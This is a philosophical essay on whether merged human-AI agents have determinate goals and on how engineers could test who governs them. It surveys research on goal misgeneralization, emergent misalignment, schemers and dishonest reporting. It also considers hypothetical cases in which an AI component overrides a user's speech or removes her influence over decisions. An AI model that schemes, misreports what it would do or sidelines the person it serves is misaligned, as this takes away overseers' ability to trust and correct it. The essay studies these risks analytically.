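In other cases the disposition stays in place but something blocks its effect. *Teleological Dispositions* discusses Alexander Bird's example of someone who swallows a poison and then takes an antidote. The poison is still lethal, but the antidote stops it from killing this person. Philosophers call such a blocker a *mask*, following Mark Johnston. Suppose an AI component regularly breaks the woman's spending limits, but staff at the manufacturer reverse every transfer within the hour. Her bank balance looks just as it would if the AI component kept to her limits. If the company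 dismissed those staff, her savings would be at risk even though the AI component hadn't changed.

The deflationist can reply that these cases only call for more careful conditionals, ones that also cover serious conflicts and the Saturday after the staff leave. For many purposes, the conditional is what people need. Someone deciding whether to touch Martin's wire should know that she would get a shock, and it would be foolish to reassure her that the wire is dead. Similarly, the woman with the stress monitor needs to know what her AI component would do in a crisis, even if it defers to her until then.

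An electrician who comes to repair the wire needs to know more than this, because the fault is in the machine. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis makes a related point about a disc that would give him a sensation of yellow if he and it came together. We could say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the two form a system disposed to respond when its parts meet. He says the choice doesn't matter in simple cases, but in a finkish case the meeting might change his dispositions, the disc's, or both.

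The rows of a composite's profile describe the two-part system as a whole. A row might show that deference fails in serious conflicts, but not whether the AI component stops yielding or the woman's distress makes her brain signal unreadable. The first problem calls for new rules and the second for a better sensor, so engineers also need rows about each component.

Lewis proposed to repair the simple explanation by asking, roughly, what a thing would do if it kept the internal property that underlies its disposition. He meant this to deal with finks, but Gundersen (2017), in *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, reports that the philosophers Bird and Choi have argued that masks still defeat it. Engineers could follow Lewis by turning off the stress monitor and then staging a serious conflict. They would learn whether the AI component's ordinary rules are deferential, which would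 help them repair it, but not what will happen to the woman, who has to face the conflict with the monitor on.

### A brain and its duplicate

The conflict test also works only when the components disagree, and they might agree for a long time. In Dennett's story *Where Am I?*, the narrator's brain sits in a vat and controls his body by radio. Technicians have built a computer duplicate of the brain. Both receive every signal from the body, and their outputs have been identical over weeks of checking. A switch determines whose outputs reach the body. When the narrator flips it mid-sentence, his speech continues without a pause.

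The narrator keeps the switch and leaves its two positions unmarked. It no longer bothers him that he can't tell whether Yorick or Hubert is running his body, and he calls this one of those "philosophical truths of underwhelming significance". Then he flips the switch in front of an audience, and someone else begins to speak through his mouth. About two weeks earlier, Yorick and Hubert had begun to differ slightly, and the difference grew quickly because it affected how each processed the next signal. Ever since, the one without control of the body had been hearing his own voice say things he didn't mean.

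Dennett's story is about where and who a person is, but it can be adapted to the question of who governs. In the adapted version, an AI component has learned to predict a woman so well that every message it drafts is the one she would have written. As long as this lasts, nobody could tell from the messages whether her choices or the component's drafts produce them. She might not be able to tell either.

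The engineers need not wait for the human and the AI component to drift apart to find out which one is in control. In the story, the narrator faints if he turns off Yorick's transmitter while the switch is set to the brain, and feels nothing if he does so while it is set to the computer. Cutting one connection therefore shows which one controls the body, even when weeks of watching the body could not. The engineers could also tell only the AI component that a meeting had moved to Thursday, and see whether the next message mentioned Thursday. So this is only a case of underdetermination. As long as the human and the AI component would make the same choice in every situation, it is hard to see why anyone should care which one is in control.

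A complete account of what the narrator's body would do in every situation leaves out how those two weeks felt to whoever was trapped inside, unable to control it. In a composite, the human could be the one trapped. Suppose the woman can speak only through her implant, and its software completes her sentences from its model of her. If the model no longer matched her, she might try to object and hear herself cheerfully agree.

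The veto test would not help her. Engineers who inferred her intentions from the implant's output would conclude that she had never tried to stop anything. To run the test properly, they would need a signal from her that bypassed the AI component, such as raw brain recordings, or a blink if she can still move her eyes.

### Conflict that never arises

An AI component that could change what the woman wants would not need to win conflicts with her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a dog with blond hair. Her father, who doesn't know this, brings home a blond Labrador puppy and a black one, and tells her to pick up whichever she likes. She happily picks up the black one. If she had wanted the blond one, she would have picked it up, but she couldn't have wanted it, so she wasn't able to choose it.

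The disconnection test has the same form. Even if an implant had removed a woman's ability to want it switched off, it would still be true that the coupling would end if she tried to end it.

The influence test, the deflationist's answer to this, resembles the method researchers use to study whether AI systems change people's opinions. In a typical experiment, they ask people how much they agree with a claim, randomly assign some of them to talk with an AI system that argues for it, and then ask everyone again. Experiments like this have found that AI systems can shift people's views through conversation, without access to their brains.

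Such a comparison measures how much people's views changed, but we may also want to know how the change was brought about. Suppose two AI assistants each raise support for a new railway from 40% to 50% among the people who talk to them. One gives accurate figures for journey times and costs, while the other flatters people and hides the costs. Both effects are ten percentage points, but most of us would object only to the second assistant's methods.

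The comparison also requires people whom the assistant has not influenced. Comparing Ines's evenings works if the stimulation's effect wears off by morning. But if a woman has had an implant for twenty years, switching it off for two weeks shows what she wants after twenty years of its influence and two weeks without it.

Enemark thinks a close enough coupling could remove even the idea of disagreeing. His example is "Loyal Wingmen", armed drones that would use AI to fly alongside a fighter jet, perhaps five to each pilot. A pilot who supervised them through a brain-computer interface might be able to stop a mistaken strike sooner, because brain reactions are typically faster than hand movements. But the interface would also send the AI's data straight into the pilot's brain. The pilot might come to feel at one with the AI, and the idea of "overriding" it could then stop making sense to him.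 Enemark argues that human moral agency would then have no independent influence over the weapon.

He is speculating about an interface that nobody has built. His evidence is for the milder problem that people trust automated systems too much. For example, operators of the Patriot air defence system failed to override it when it identified friendly aircraft as enemies, and he thinks excessive trust was probably the cause. He also cites analysts who expect the opposite of what he does. A 2020 study from the research organisation RAND predicted that brain-computer interfaces might become the only way for people to keep pace with machines in war.

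A person who feels at one with an AI might still be able to override it in a meaningful sense. People often reject their own first thoughts, so a pilot who mistook the AI's judgement for his own could still reconsider it. However, he might have lost any independent way to check it. If the AI had labelled an airliner as a bomber and put that label directly into his mind, he would still be thinking of the aircraft as a bomber when he reconsidered.

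This pilot passes the veto test, since any strike he tried to stop would stop. The deflationist can add a row for whether he *would* try if the target were an airliner, which engineers could test in a flight simulator. This is a good reply because it turns a vague worry about merging minds into something engineers can measure, but it depends on everyone agreeing that he ought to spare the airliner. A similar row for Ines's evenings would be much harder to write, because engineers don't know whether she ought to want to work.

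### Whether a longer list is enough

Many of the added rows are about mechanism, such as what the pair would do without the standby device or with the stress monitor turned off. These are ordinary engineering questions, but someone has to decide what to remove. Black's computer is easy to remove from Jones, who was a complete person before Black installed it. An AI component is harder to remove because it is part of the composite. Suppose software helps a woman speak and also blocks her from saying certain things. Engineers could remove the block and keep the help, but only by treating the help as part of how she speaks and the block as interference.

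Philosophers have a similar dispute about Jones. Some think he was able to do otherwise, because his own capacities would have led him to do something else if nothing had impeded them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a delicate question whether they are entitled to ignore Black in this way, and leaves it open.

Fischer and Ravizza also require the mechanism to be the person's own. She makes it her own by taking responsibility for it, which means coming to see herself as the agent of what it does. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (Ovenden, 2018) explains this requirement before offering a counterexample to their theory. The requirement is attractive for composites because a woman could adopt her AI component's help as part of how she acts, much as Patient 6 came to feel that her implant was her. But an implant that can change what she wants might also change what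 she sees as her own doing.

The deflationist might then add rows about history, including how the woman came to have her present wants. In later work, Frankfurt held that someone acts of her own free will if she acts on the desire she wants to act on, however she came to have it. On this view, an addict who is glad to be moved by his craving takes his drug freely. Critics asked whether he would still take it freely if the drug had also caused his gladness. We could ask the same about Ines if the stimulation made her both want to work in the evenings and feel glad that she did.

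Perhaps Ines would have wanted to rest if she had never had the stimulation. But she would also have wanted different things if she had had different parents, or if a friend had never lent her a novel about a trial, and nobody thinks the friend took over her life. A complete history would contain thousands of conditionals like these, and we could not tell from them alone which influences left her wants her own.

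One way to sort them is to apply Fischer and Ravizza's idea to the influences themselves, asking whether each would still have worked if the person had had good reason to resist it. If Ines had had good reason not to become a lawyer, she could have seen this and put the novel down. The stimulation fails the test because it makes her want to work whether or not she has any reason to. The flattering assistant would also fail, because people who had good reason to oppose the railway would never have heard about the cost. So the deflationist can add a row for each influence, asking this question about the woman.

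This row distinguishes influences that the earlier rows could not, without referring to who governs. But to fill it in, we have to know what counts as a good reason for her. If her children miss her in the evenings, that is a good reason to stop working only if she cares more about them than about her clients. She says she doesn't, but she has said so only since the stimulation began.

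## The argument that indeterminate goals are a danger

Engineers can keep adding rows to Ines's profile, but they can only test situations that they have thought of and know how to stage. For every other situation, they have to predict what the pair will do from what it has done so far. The risk view starts from this need to predict:

1. A goal ascription is useful because it lets people predict what a system will do in situations where nobody has observed it.
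2. When several goal ascriptions fit everything a composite has done, they can give different predictions about situations unlike those.
3. If nothing favours one of these ascriptions over the others, none of them justifies a prediction about the new situations.
4. A powerful composite will meet such situations, and some of what it does in them will be serious and hard to undo.
5. So a powerful composite with indeterminate goals is dangerous, because nobody can say beforehand how it will behave in them.

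AI researchers have worried about single AI systems in this way, and applying the argument to composites extends it.

Indeterminate goals are dangerous in situations where the surviving ascriptions make different predictions. Rescaling the AI component's preferences left every choice the same, so that kind of indeterminacy is harmless. Brown and Jones, by contrast, disagreed about whether Ella would live. Even ascriptions that conflict like theirs will agree about many unfamiliar situations. For example, Ana and Ben would both expect the human-AI pair to leave a burning building, and an engineer can rely on that without choosing between their ascriptions.

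A deflationist will object that this argument depends on our not knowing what the pair will do. Someone who knew how it would act in every situation would have no reason to fear the indeterminacy.

The objection is mostly right, but indeterminacy makes the engineers' ignorance harder to remedy. Suppose "she governs" and "it governs" give opposite predictions in 20 worrying situations. If either account describes the pair well, a single well-chosen test could show the engineers which one, and they could then predict the other 19 results. But if the pair follows her in some of the situations and the AI component in the rest, with no pattern anyone can find, each test settles only one situation, and the engineers would have to stage all 20.

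### Undetermined and unconstrained

Even if a composite's goals are indeterminate, it could not do just anything, because what it does depends on the state of the person's brain, the software, the coupling rule and the signals that reach them. (If the software makes some choices at random, these things fix the probabilities instead.) When a client first threatens to sue Ines, the composite will send him some reply, and a perfect simulation of both components would show which one. But people can have good reason for caution when they don't know what the outcome will be, even if it is already determined. A bridge whose plans have gone missing will either hold a forty-tonne lorry or collapse under it, and the driver still has a good reason not to cross.

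Indeterminate goals give other people no firm basis for conclusions about the pair. An observer who knows only that both ascriptions fit cannot predict the reply. The manufacturer cannot assure clients that the pair will keep their secrets in a crisis, because that assurance would rest on one ascription when a rival ascription has equal support. The claim that the pair serves Ines's goals rules out very little if people can describe anything the pair does as serving her goals badly.

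Developers of ordinary AI systems already have some of this trouble. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training is so complex that they cannot fully predict or control how a model will behave.

### A thousand decisions without a conflict

Suppose engineers pick 1,000 of a pair's decisions at random and find that the human and the AI component preferred the same action every time. This doesn't show that they never disagree. If a fraction p of the pair's decisions are conflict cases, the chance of finding none in 1,000 is

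(1 − p)^1000

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. So the engineers can be 95% confident that conflicts make up no more than about 0.3% of such decisions. If the pair goes on to make a million similar ones, about 3,000 of them could be conflicts.

As with the weights, the agreements are no evidence about who would prevail in those 3,000. Sampling more ordinary decisions would lower the 0.3% bound but wouldn't provide that evidence. Staging 100 conflicts would be better. If the woman won them all, the same calculation would show that she loses no more than about 3% of conflicts like those. If both bounds hold, she would lose at most about 90 times in the million decisions.

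Both bounds depend on future decisions resembling the sampled ones. If the engineers took their sample in a year when the woman was well and her investments were rising, the calculation puts no limit on how often she and the AI component would disagree in a year when she was ill and the market crashed.

### Why a composite may be worse placed than an AI system alone

No study has compared how merged human-AI agents and single AI systems behave in unfamiliar situations, so the argument that merged agents would handle such situations worse is based on how people are likely to build and use them.

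Designers tend to build and test couplings in which the human and the AI have the same goal. In the UCLA experiment, the researchers told the participants which block to move, and the copilot was meant to help them move it. Commercial pressure would probably strengthen this tendency, since few customers would put up with an implant that kept disagreeing with them. The makers of a popular device would then have few recorded conflicts to learn from.

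The human component also changes with use. A woman who has accepted good suggestions for two years may stop reading them, and may forget how to manage without them. If engineers ran the veto test in her first month, when she was still paying attention, the result may no longer hold. Software can change too, but its makers usually know when they have updated it.

New abilities bring new situations. A woman who bought shares twice a year before her implant might, with it, trade in forty markets while she sleeps. Her past and the AI component's training may give no indication of what the pair would do if all forty crashed on the same night.

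On the other hand, a composite includes a person. People often handle unfamiliar situations sensibly, and the person may notice that something has gone badly wrong when software would carry on. This is a considerable advantage over an AI system alone, provided that she is awake, has time to act, and has not come to share the AI component's goals.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known evidence that a system can appear to have one goal in training and another afterwards comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an AI agent to play CoinRun, in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels,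 all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" required the same moves.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent's skills carried over to the new levels, but it seemed to pursue a different goal from the one its designers had rewarded.

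The agent's score could easily have hidden this, because a character running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have scored higher only because it was better at staying alive.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go after it in the tests, and more random placement helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level could find them anywhere. A little variety was not enough in another of Langosco and colleagues' games, in which a mouse learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they scattered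 the cheese around a region near that corner, the mouse kept using the cheese's location as a guide until the region was quite large.

The CoinRun agent's goal could have been to go right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To test this, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. Yet the critic, a second network that had guided the agent's training by estimating how well it was doing, gave its highest scores to positions just in front of the wall. The two networks had trained together on the same levels but learned different goals, and neither goal was to reach the coin.

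These results support the claim that goal ascriptions which predict the same behavior in familiar situations can predict different behavior in new ones. They also support the deflationist, because in each case the researchers found out what the agent would do by testing it. The CoinRun agent's goal had been underdetermined, and moving a coin or a wall ruled out some of the candidate goals.

Another game comes closer to indeterminacy. An agent learned to go to a yellow line, and the researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training never specified whether colour or shape mattered, so the test could not show whether this choice was a mistake. An instruction to keep a woman's savings "safe" could be similarly unclear. If prices were rising fast, cash would be safe from a market crash but would buy less every month.

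In a composite, agreement between the components is like the coin at the end of the level. As long as the woman and the AI component want the same thing, "do what she wants" and "do what the AI component was trained to want" call for the same actions. Langosco and colleagues studied small networks playing simple games, so the comparison has limits. They also say that multi-agent systems do not fit naturally into their formal definition of goal misgeneralization.

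In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved how rarely two goals must conflict during training for the result to be a policy that follows the wrong one. Real training never finds the perfect policy, so suppose it can stop at any policy whose average score is within 1% of the best possible. Suppose too that the intended goal and a substitute, such as "go to the corner", call for different actions in only 0.3% of training situations. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a policy that always follows the substitute loses at most 0.3% on average, and training may stop there. If the two goals call for different actions in nearly every situation after training, the same policy can do very badly at the intended goal.

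They prove that this can happen but don't say how often it does. They also studied a remedy in which an adversary repeatedly chooses the situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible score. In their experiments this made agents more robust, though not always. The method requires a reliable score for the intended goal in the rare cases. If nobody can say which of a composite's actions would count as serving the woman's goals in those cases, its designers have no such score.

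### Narrow training and broad changes

The AI component of a likely composite would resemble a language model more than a game-playing agent, and language models can generalise in stranger ways. In *emergent misalignment*, a finished model that receives extra training on a narrow task starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original finding by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write code with security flaws and found that some then gave toxic answers to general questions. This did not happen when the code was secure, or when the training examples presented the flawed code as educational, so the apparent purpose of the flawed code seems to have mattered.

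*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training the 70-billion-parameter model Llama-3.3 on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

Emergent misalignment is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on several narrow datasets and asked them three sets of questions, the largest containing 1,414 ordinary chatbot questions. They collected 50 or 100 answers to each question and had other language models score them. One dataset paired chemistry questions from an online forum with the answers readers had rated lowest. Training on these made models broadly misaligned, but so did training on the highest-rated answers to the same questions, though to a lesser degree. Someone choosing good chemistry answers as training data would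 probably not have expected this.

However, these effects can be partly predicted. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity before the extra training to account for 20 to 50% of the variation in how it later scored on different questions. Other researchers have looked for the cause inside the models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that was strongest when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters, and calls it a "toxic persona". Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four other models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. They could make a well-behaved model misaligned in up to 62% of its answers by strengthening a single pattern, and could return misaligned models almost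 to normal by adjusting such patterns.

This counts against the claim that no ascription justifies a prediction. "It learned to write bad code" and "it learned to play a villain" both fit the extra training, and the second better predicts how the model answers questions about boredom or marriage. But researchers worked this out after seeing the answers. A manufacturer that updated an AI component with good tax advice would still have reason to check how the component treated the woman's messages to her sister.

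The evidence is also less settled than these figures may suggest. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Only 40 safe examples seemed to cure the misalignment caused by the risky advice, and afterwards the model resisted becoming misaligned again. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the model again. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than others had claimed. But their result gives little comfort to anyone who has to predict what an AI component will do, because most people would not think to check the length of the answers.

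### Failures that serve no goal

The danger in CoinRun is an agent that competently pursues the wrong thing. A system might instead fail by pursuing nothing in particular. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of AI systems' error is of each kind, using the formula

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the error in a system's average behaviour, and *variance* is how much its behaviour scatters around that average. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has only bias. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for that model and 1 for a model whose errors are all inconsistent.

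The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 attempts at each. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time.

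Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a bad goal is less likely. This is evidence against the version of the risk view on which the AI component has a hidden aim that it will pursue when it gets the chance. But it supports the broader worry about prediction, since an engineer who ran the disconnection test once on a component like Sonnet 4 might see an outcome that she would never see again. Running the test 30 times could at least show her that the outcomes vary. Repeating the CoinRun agent's training levels, by contrast, would have revealed nothing, because the agent consistently ran to the right.

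The prediction warrants caution. A system can make fewer errors overall even if variance accounts for a larger share of them. The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues think there was no meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. Where there is such a gap, they worry that bias would come to account for most of the error as systems improve.

Applying the method to a composite raises a problem, because bias can only be measured against a target. Suppose the woman's goals call for investing $200 a month and the AI component's call for $400. The pair invests $380 in half the months and $420 in the other half, for an average of $400 and a variance of 400 (20²). Measured against her goals, bias² is 40,000 (200²), and variance makes up about 1% of the error. Measured against the AI component's goals, there is no bias, and variance makes up all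 of the error. The same purchases can look like steady pursuit of the wrong goal or like noise around the right one, depending on whose goals are the target. But the variance is 400 either way, so engineers can measure how erratic a pair is without deciding whose goals it serves.

Erratic behaviour is sometimes easy to reduce. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of a model's attempts at a question, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts. But they point out that actions in the world are often irreversible. A human-AI pair selling a house, for example, can't make the sale several times and average the results.

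### Counting the goals that fit

So far, the risk view is only that people may be unable to predict a composite, but some writers argue that bad outcomes are likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, argue that a great many goals fit the same training, so developers should not expect to get the one they wanted.

Belrose and Pope attack an argument of this type that Carlsmith set out. It concerns *schemers*, AI systems that behave well in training only because this will help them pursue some other goal later. The argument is that almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to scheme, while behaving well for its own sake requires fairly specific goals. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well in training, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith put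 more weight on the looser argument that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything general. Suppose a network has to learn to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, so the network could answer those 992 correctly and do almost anything on the rest. The functions that get most of the other sums wrong outnumber those that get most of them right by a margin too large for ordinary software to compute. Yet networks trained on this problem do learn to add numbers they have not seen, whereas counting possibilities would lead us to expect them to memorise their examples and fail on everything else.

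Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad networks exist by deliberately producing some that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. These were often similar to the networks that ordinary training finds, yet in their example ordinary training avoided them and reached 98.5% accuracy on new data. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't infer how likely training is to select a bad network from how many are possible. They think the looser version of the argument fails for the same reason.

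They are right that counting is a poor guide, and this weakens any argument that moves directly from "many goals fit" to "we will probably get a bad one". But it does not follow that training will select the goal the designers had in mind. The new sums were of the same kind as the old ones. The CoinRun agent had not memorised its levels either, and it coped well with new ones by following a simple rule that the designers had not intended.

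Belrose and Pope also claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise as people want, since otherwise it would not be economically useful. They cite John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance in training predicts performance on new data very well, even when the new data look fairly different. This is good evidence that surprises are the exception. But AI products are useful partly because developers notice when a model has learned the wrong thing and change its training. Langosco and colleagues did this when they moved 2% of the coins, but developers can do it only for failures they find.

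The risk view can survive without the counting argument. Yudkowsky and Soares need bad goals to be likely, whereas the risk view needs only two live ascriptions that disagree about something serious. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) reach a similarly modest result about whether developers can train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly about things they cannot check. A system might learn to say what it believes or what its evaluators would accept as true. If the evaluators are right about everything they check, an honest system and a dishonest one both get full marks. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training based only on feedback about a system's behaviour is *certain* to produce the honest one. Belrose and Pope could accept this, since the proof does not show that the dishonest one is likely.

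The theorem does mean that engineers should not just take an AI component's word for what it would do in a serious conflict. A similar problem arises with the woman's approval. If the component learns from her reactions, it might learn to do what she wants or to do what she will approve of. Both lead to the same actions when she can see the results, but not when a bad investment takes ten years to fail.

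This evidence about training applies to only part of a composite. *Gradient descent*, the method that adjusts a network's connections step by step to reduce its errors, shaped the AI component and perhaps some of the coupling rule, but not the woman. We can't use Belrose and Pope's addition networks to predict what she would do if her father fell ill. Her friends could probably make a good guess, because they know her and have seen other people in the same position. Their knowledge is better evidence about the human component than any benchmark provides.

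But the friends have experience only with people who lack AI components, and the benchmarks cover only AI systems without people. Even if both components handle a new situation well, the pair may not. For example, if one component would steer left of a tree and the other right, averaging their routes could lead into the tree. Whether the pair would pay for her father's care depends partly on how the coupling rule treats her brain signals when she is frightened, and her friends and the developers may never have seen those signals.

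## How an indeterminate composite settles its goals, and what designers can do

When the woman's father falls ill, she and her AI component will have to do something, and keeping the investments is one option. An agent with unsettled goals cannot put off every choice until somebody settles them. It may also change its goals as it thinks about them.

Rob Bensinger describes how this could go in a comment on *Alignment is mostly about making cognition aimable at all* (2023), by Nate Soares (So8res). He imagines an AI system that tries to make lots of watery-looking stuff and then learns that there are two kinds, ordinary water and heavy water, which contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen about twice as heavy as the usual one. The system might spend much of its effort making one kind and then undoing that work to make the other. It might think about its values and conclude that heavy water is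 what it really likes. Or it might decide to put 90% of its resources into heavy water and 10% into ordinary water.

Bensinger thinks some questions about these outcomes may be matters of semantics. If the system keeps going back and forth, we could call it one conflicted agent or several agents fighting for control. If it switches to heavy water, we could say that its goal changed or that it discovered what its goal had meant, and its behaviour would probably look the same either way. A deflationist would agree, but which kind of water the system ends up making is a question of fact.

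PabloAMC, the reader Bensinger was answering, also suggests that an agent unsure which water to make may avoid irreversible steps that would help a little on one reading of its goal and do great harm on the other.

In the post, Soares clarifies his view without arguing for it. He predicts that the first AI minds people build will be a mess, with no clearly separate goal that the rest of the system pursues. What such a mind eventually does would depend on the details of how it reflects and resolves its inner tensions. He expects that a strongly superintelligent system would have finished this process and settled on a particular goal. PabloAMC doubts this because humans, the only general intelligence we know of, stay unsure about their goals.

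### Who settles what the composite wants

All three were writing about single AI systems, but a composite could face the same problem. Suppose the woman told the pair to keep her savings safe, and prices start to rise quickly. "Safe" could mean that neither she nor the AI lets the number of dollars fall, or that they preserve what the dollars can buy. Under the first meaning, the pair should hold cash, and under the second, perhaps shares. The pair could hesitate, choose one, or split the money.

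A composite agent can lose money when control passes back and forth between its components. *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó, 2026) studies human-AI pairs that alternate control in this way. In one of its examples, the human rates three options at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the AI system rates them at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose the options are cash, bonds and shares, each switch costs $20, and the pair starts with shares. The human controls the first two decisions and moves the money into bonds, then into cash. The AI system then takes control and moves it back into shares. The pair has spent $60 and owns what it owned at the start, although each component's preferences were consistent.

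If the pair reflects on what "safe" means, the result may depend on which component runs the reflection. Suppose the AI component drafts a statement of the pair's aims for the woman to approve. She could reject it, but she might also accept a statement she would not have written herself.

It also matters which component holds the memory. Suppose the pair's records contain 60 decisions in which she was cautious and 40 in which she took a risk. If the AI component shows her ten of the 40, every example will be true, and she may conclude that she has always been fairly bold. A search that ranked her past decisions by how much money they made could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

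How often each component revisits the pair's aims also matters. Suppose she thinks about her finances for an hour every Sunday, while the AI component revises its summary of those aims after each of its 40 daily trades, making 280 revisions a week. Each revision might be too small to notice, and she reflects only on the last one.

So "who governs?" can be asked again as "who settles what the composite wants?" The new question seems harder to dismiss, since the answer affects everything the pair does afterwards. The deflationist replies that how the pair settles its goals is one more disposition to test. Engineers could let the woman write the first draft in some trials and the AI component in others. They could also vary which memories the AI component retrieves, or give the woman a day to think instead of a minute. If the pair interprets "safe" as cash when she drafts and as shares when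 the AI component drafts, then on this view whoever drafts settles what the pair wants, and there is no further question about who is really in charge of its aims.

I think this is the right account of what the question means, but the disposition is unusually hard to test because asking the woman what she meant by "safe" may make her decide. By the second trial she has made up her mind, and engineers can't restore her to an earlier version as they could with software. They could compare 50 pairs who draft in one order with 50 who draft in the other, but this would only show what usually happens. If Soares is right that the details of reflection matter so much, small differences between the rehearsal and the real case could also change the result.

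### Would the AI component remove the human?

Bensinger also imagines an agent with two parts, one that makes heavy water on Mondays and Tuesdays and another that makes ordinary water on the other days. Each part could make more of what it wants by disempowering the other, so one may try and succeed. If neither does, they may agree to merge into a new agent with a compromise goal, because both lose when they undo each other's work.

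niplav's worry about merging has the same form, since an AI system with a different objective from the human's does better if she cannot interfere. niplav concludes that merging could help to make AI safe only if the AI system already shared the human's aims or was not a maximiser.

The argument assumes that the AI component has a determinate goal. Suppose that "make her savings grow" and "do what she would approve of if she could see everything" are equally good ascriptions of its goal. Her savings grow by $10,000 a year when she interferes and would grow by $11,000 if she couldn't. Removing her influence is worth $1,000 a year on the first ascription, but on the second it would be one of the worst things the component could do. If both ascriptions remain acceptable given all the facts, there is no fact of the matter about whether the component has a reason to remove her influence.

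This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the argument works even without a fully determinate goal if every acceptable ascription favours removal. "Make her savings grow" and "trade as often as possible" are different goals, but a cautious woman gets in the way of both. The AI component's goal might also become determinate later. If the component reflects and settles on growth in June, it will have a reason to remove her that it lacked in May. Soares thinks that if a system can find actions that force the future into a narrow range of outcomes, we can usually describe it as pursuing some objective, even while it is still a mess inside.

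The woman could also lose her influence without the AI component having any reason to remove it. If its designers train it to interrupt her less often, it might learn to skip the questions that took her longest to answer, which were probably the important ones. The manufacturer might also have a reason to remove her influence. niplav points out that once AI systems are better than people at most parts of a task, the human becomes the bottleneck, and a merged pair may lose out to an AI system working alone. A company with such competitors would be tempted to route decisions around her, and its goals would be easy to identify.

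A test of her power would detect the loss in all of these cases. If her objections used to stop 80% of purchases and now stop 60%, something has gone wrong, whether or not it was intended.

### Tests, goals and limits

The deflationist therefore recommends conflict tests. Engineers would stage disagreements before a device goes on sale and after every update, and repeat them every few months because the woman changes too. Some tests would check who settles an ambiguous aim, and the engineers would report each result separately.

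Some evidence suggests that people want this much detail. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of people's preferences about AI agents in everyday life and work, found that participants judged separately how much work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved, how much the AI should lead, and who should make the consequential decisions. They also valued taking part in some activities for their own sake. The study covered ordinary AI agents with no link to anyone's brain, but the findings suggest that a single score for "human control" would leave out much of what users care about.

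People who hold the risk view will say that no battery of tests covers the situations nobody thought to include. They want designers to fix a composite's goals, or at least some limits on it, before coupling the components.

Fixing a goal is difficult even for an AI system alone. Soares illustrates this with the "diamond maximizer" problem, which is to build a mind organised around the single goal of making diamond and have that goal stay fixed when the mind reflects on itself. He complains that people respond with training methods that might make an AI system care a little about diamonds in some contexts. The goal of keeping the woman's savings safe would be no easier to fix. Designers can't fix the woman's own goals at all, nor should they want to, since those goals may need to change if she has a child or loses faith in the stock market.

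Limits look more promising. Suppose the pair can never move more than $5,000 in a day unless the human types a password by hand. That limit works equally well whichever component's goals govern the pair, so engineers can install it without deciding which goals to ascribe to the pair. But limits can be too tight. This one would block an $8,000 hospital payment if she were unconscious. Limits also don't specify what the pair should do within them.

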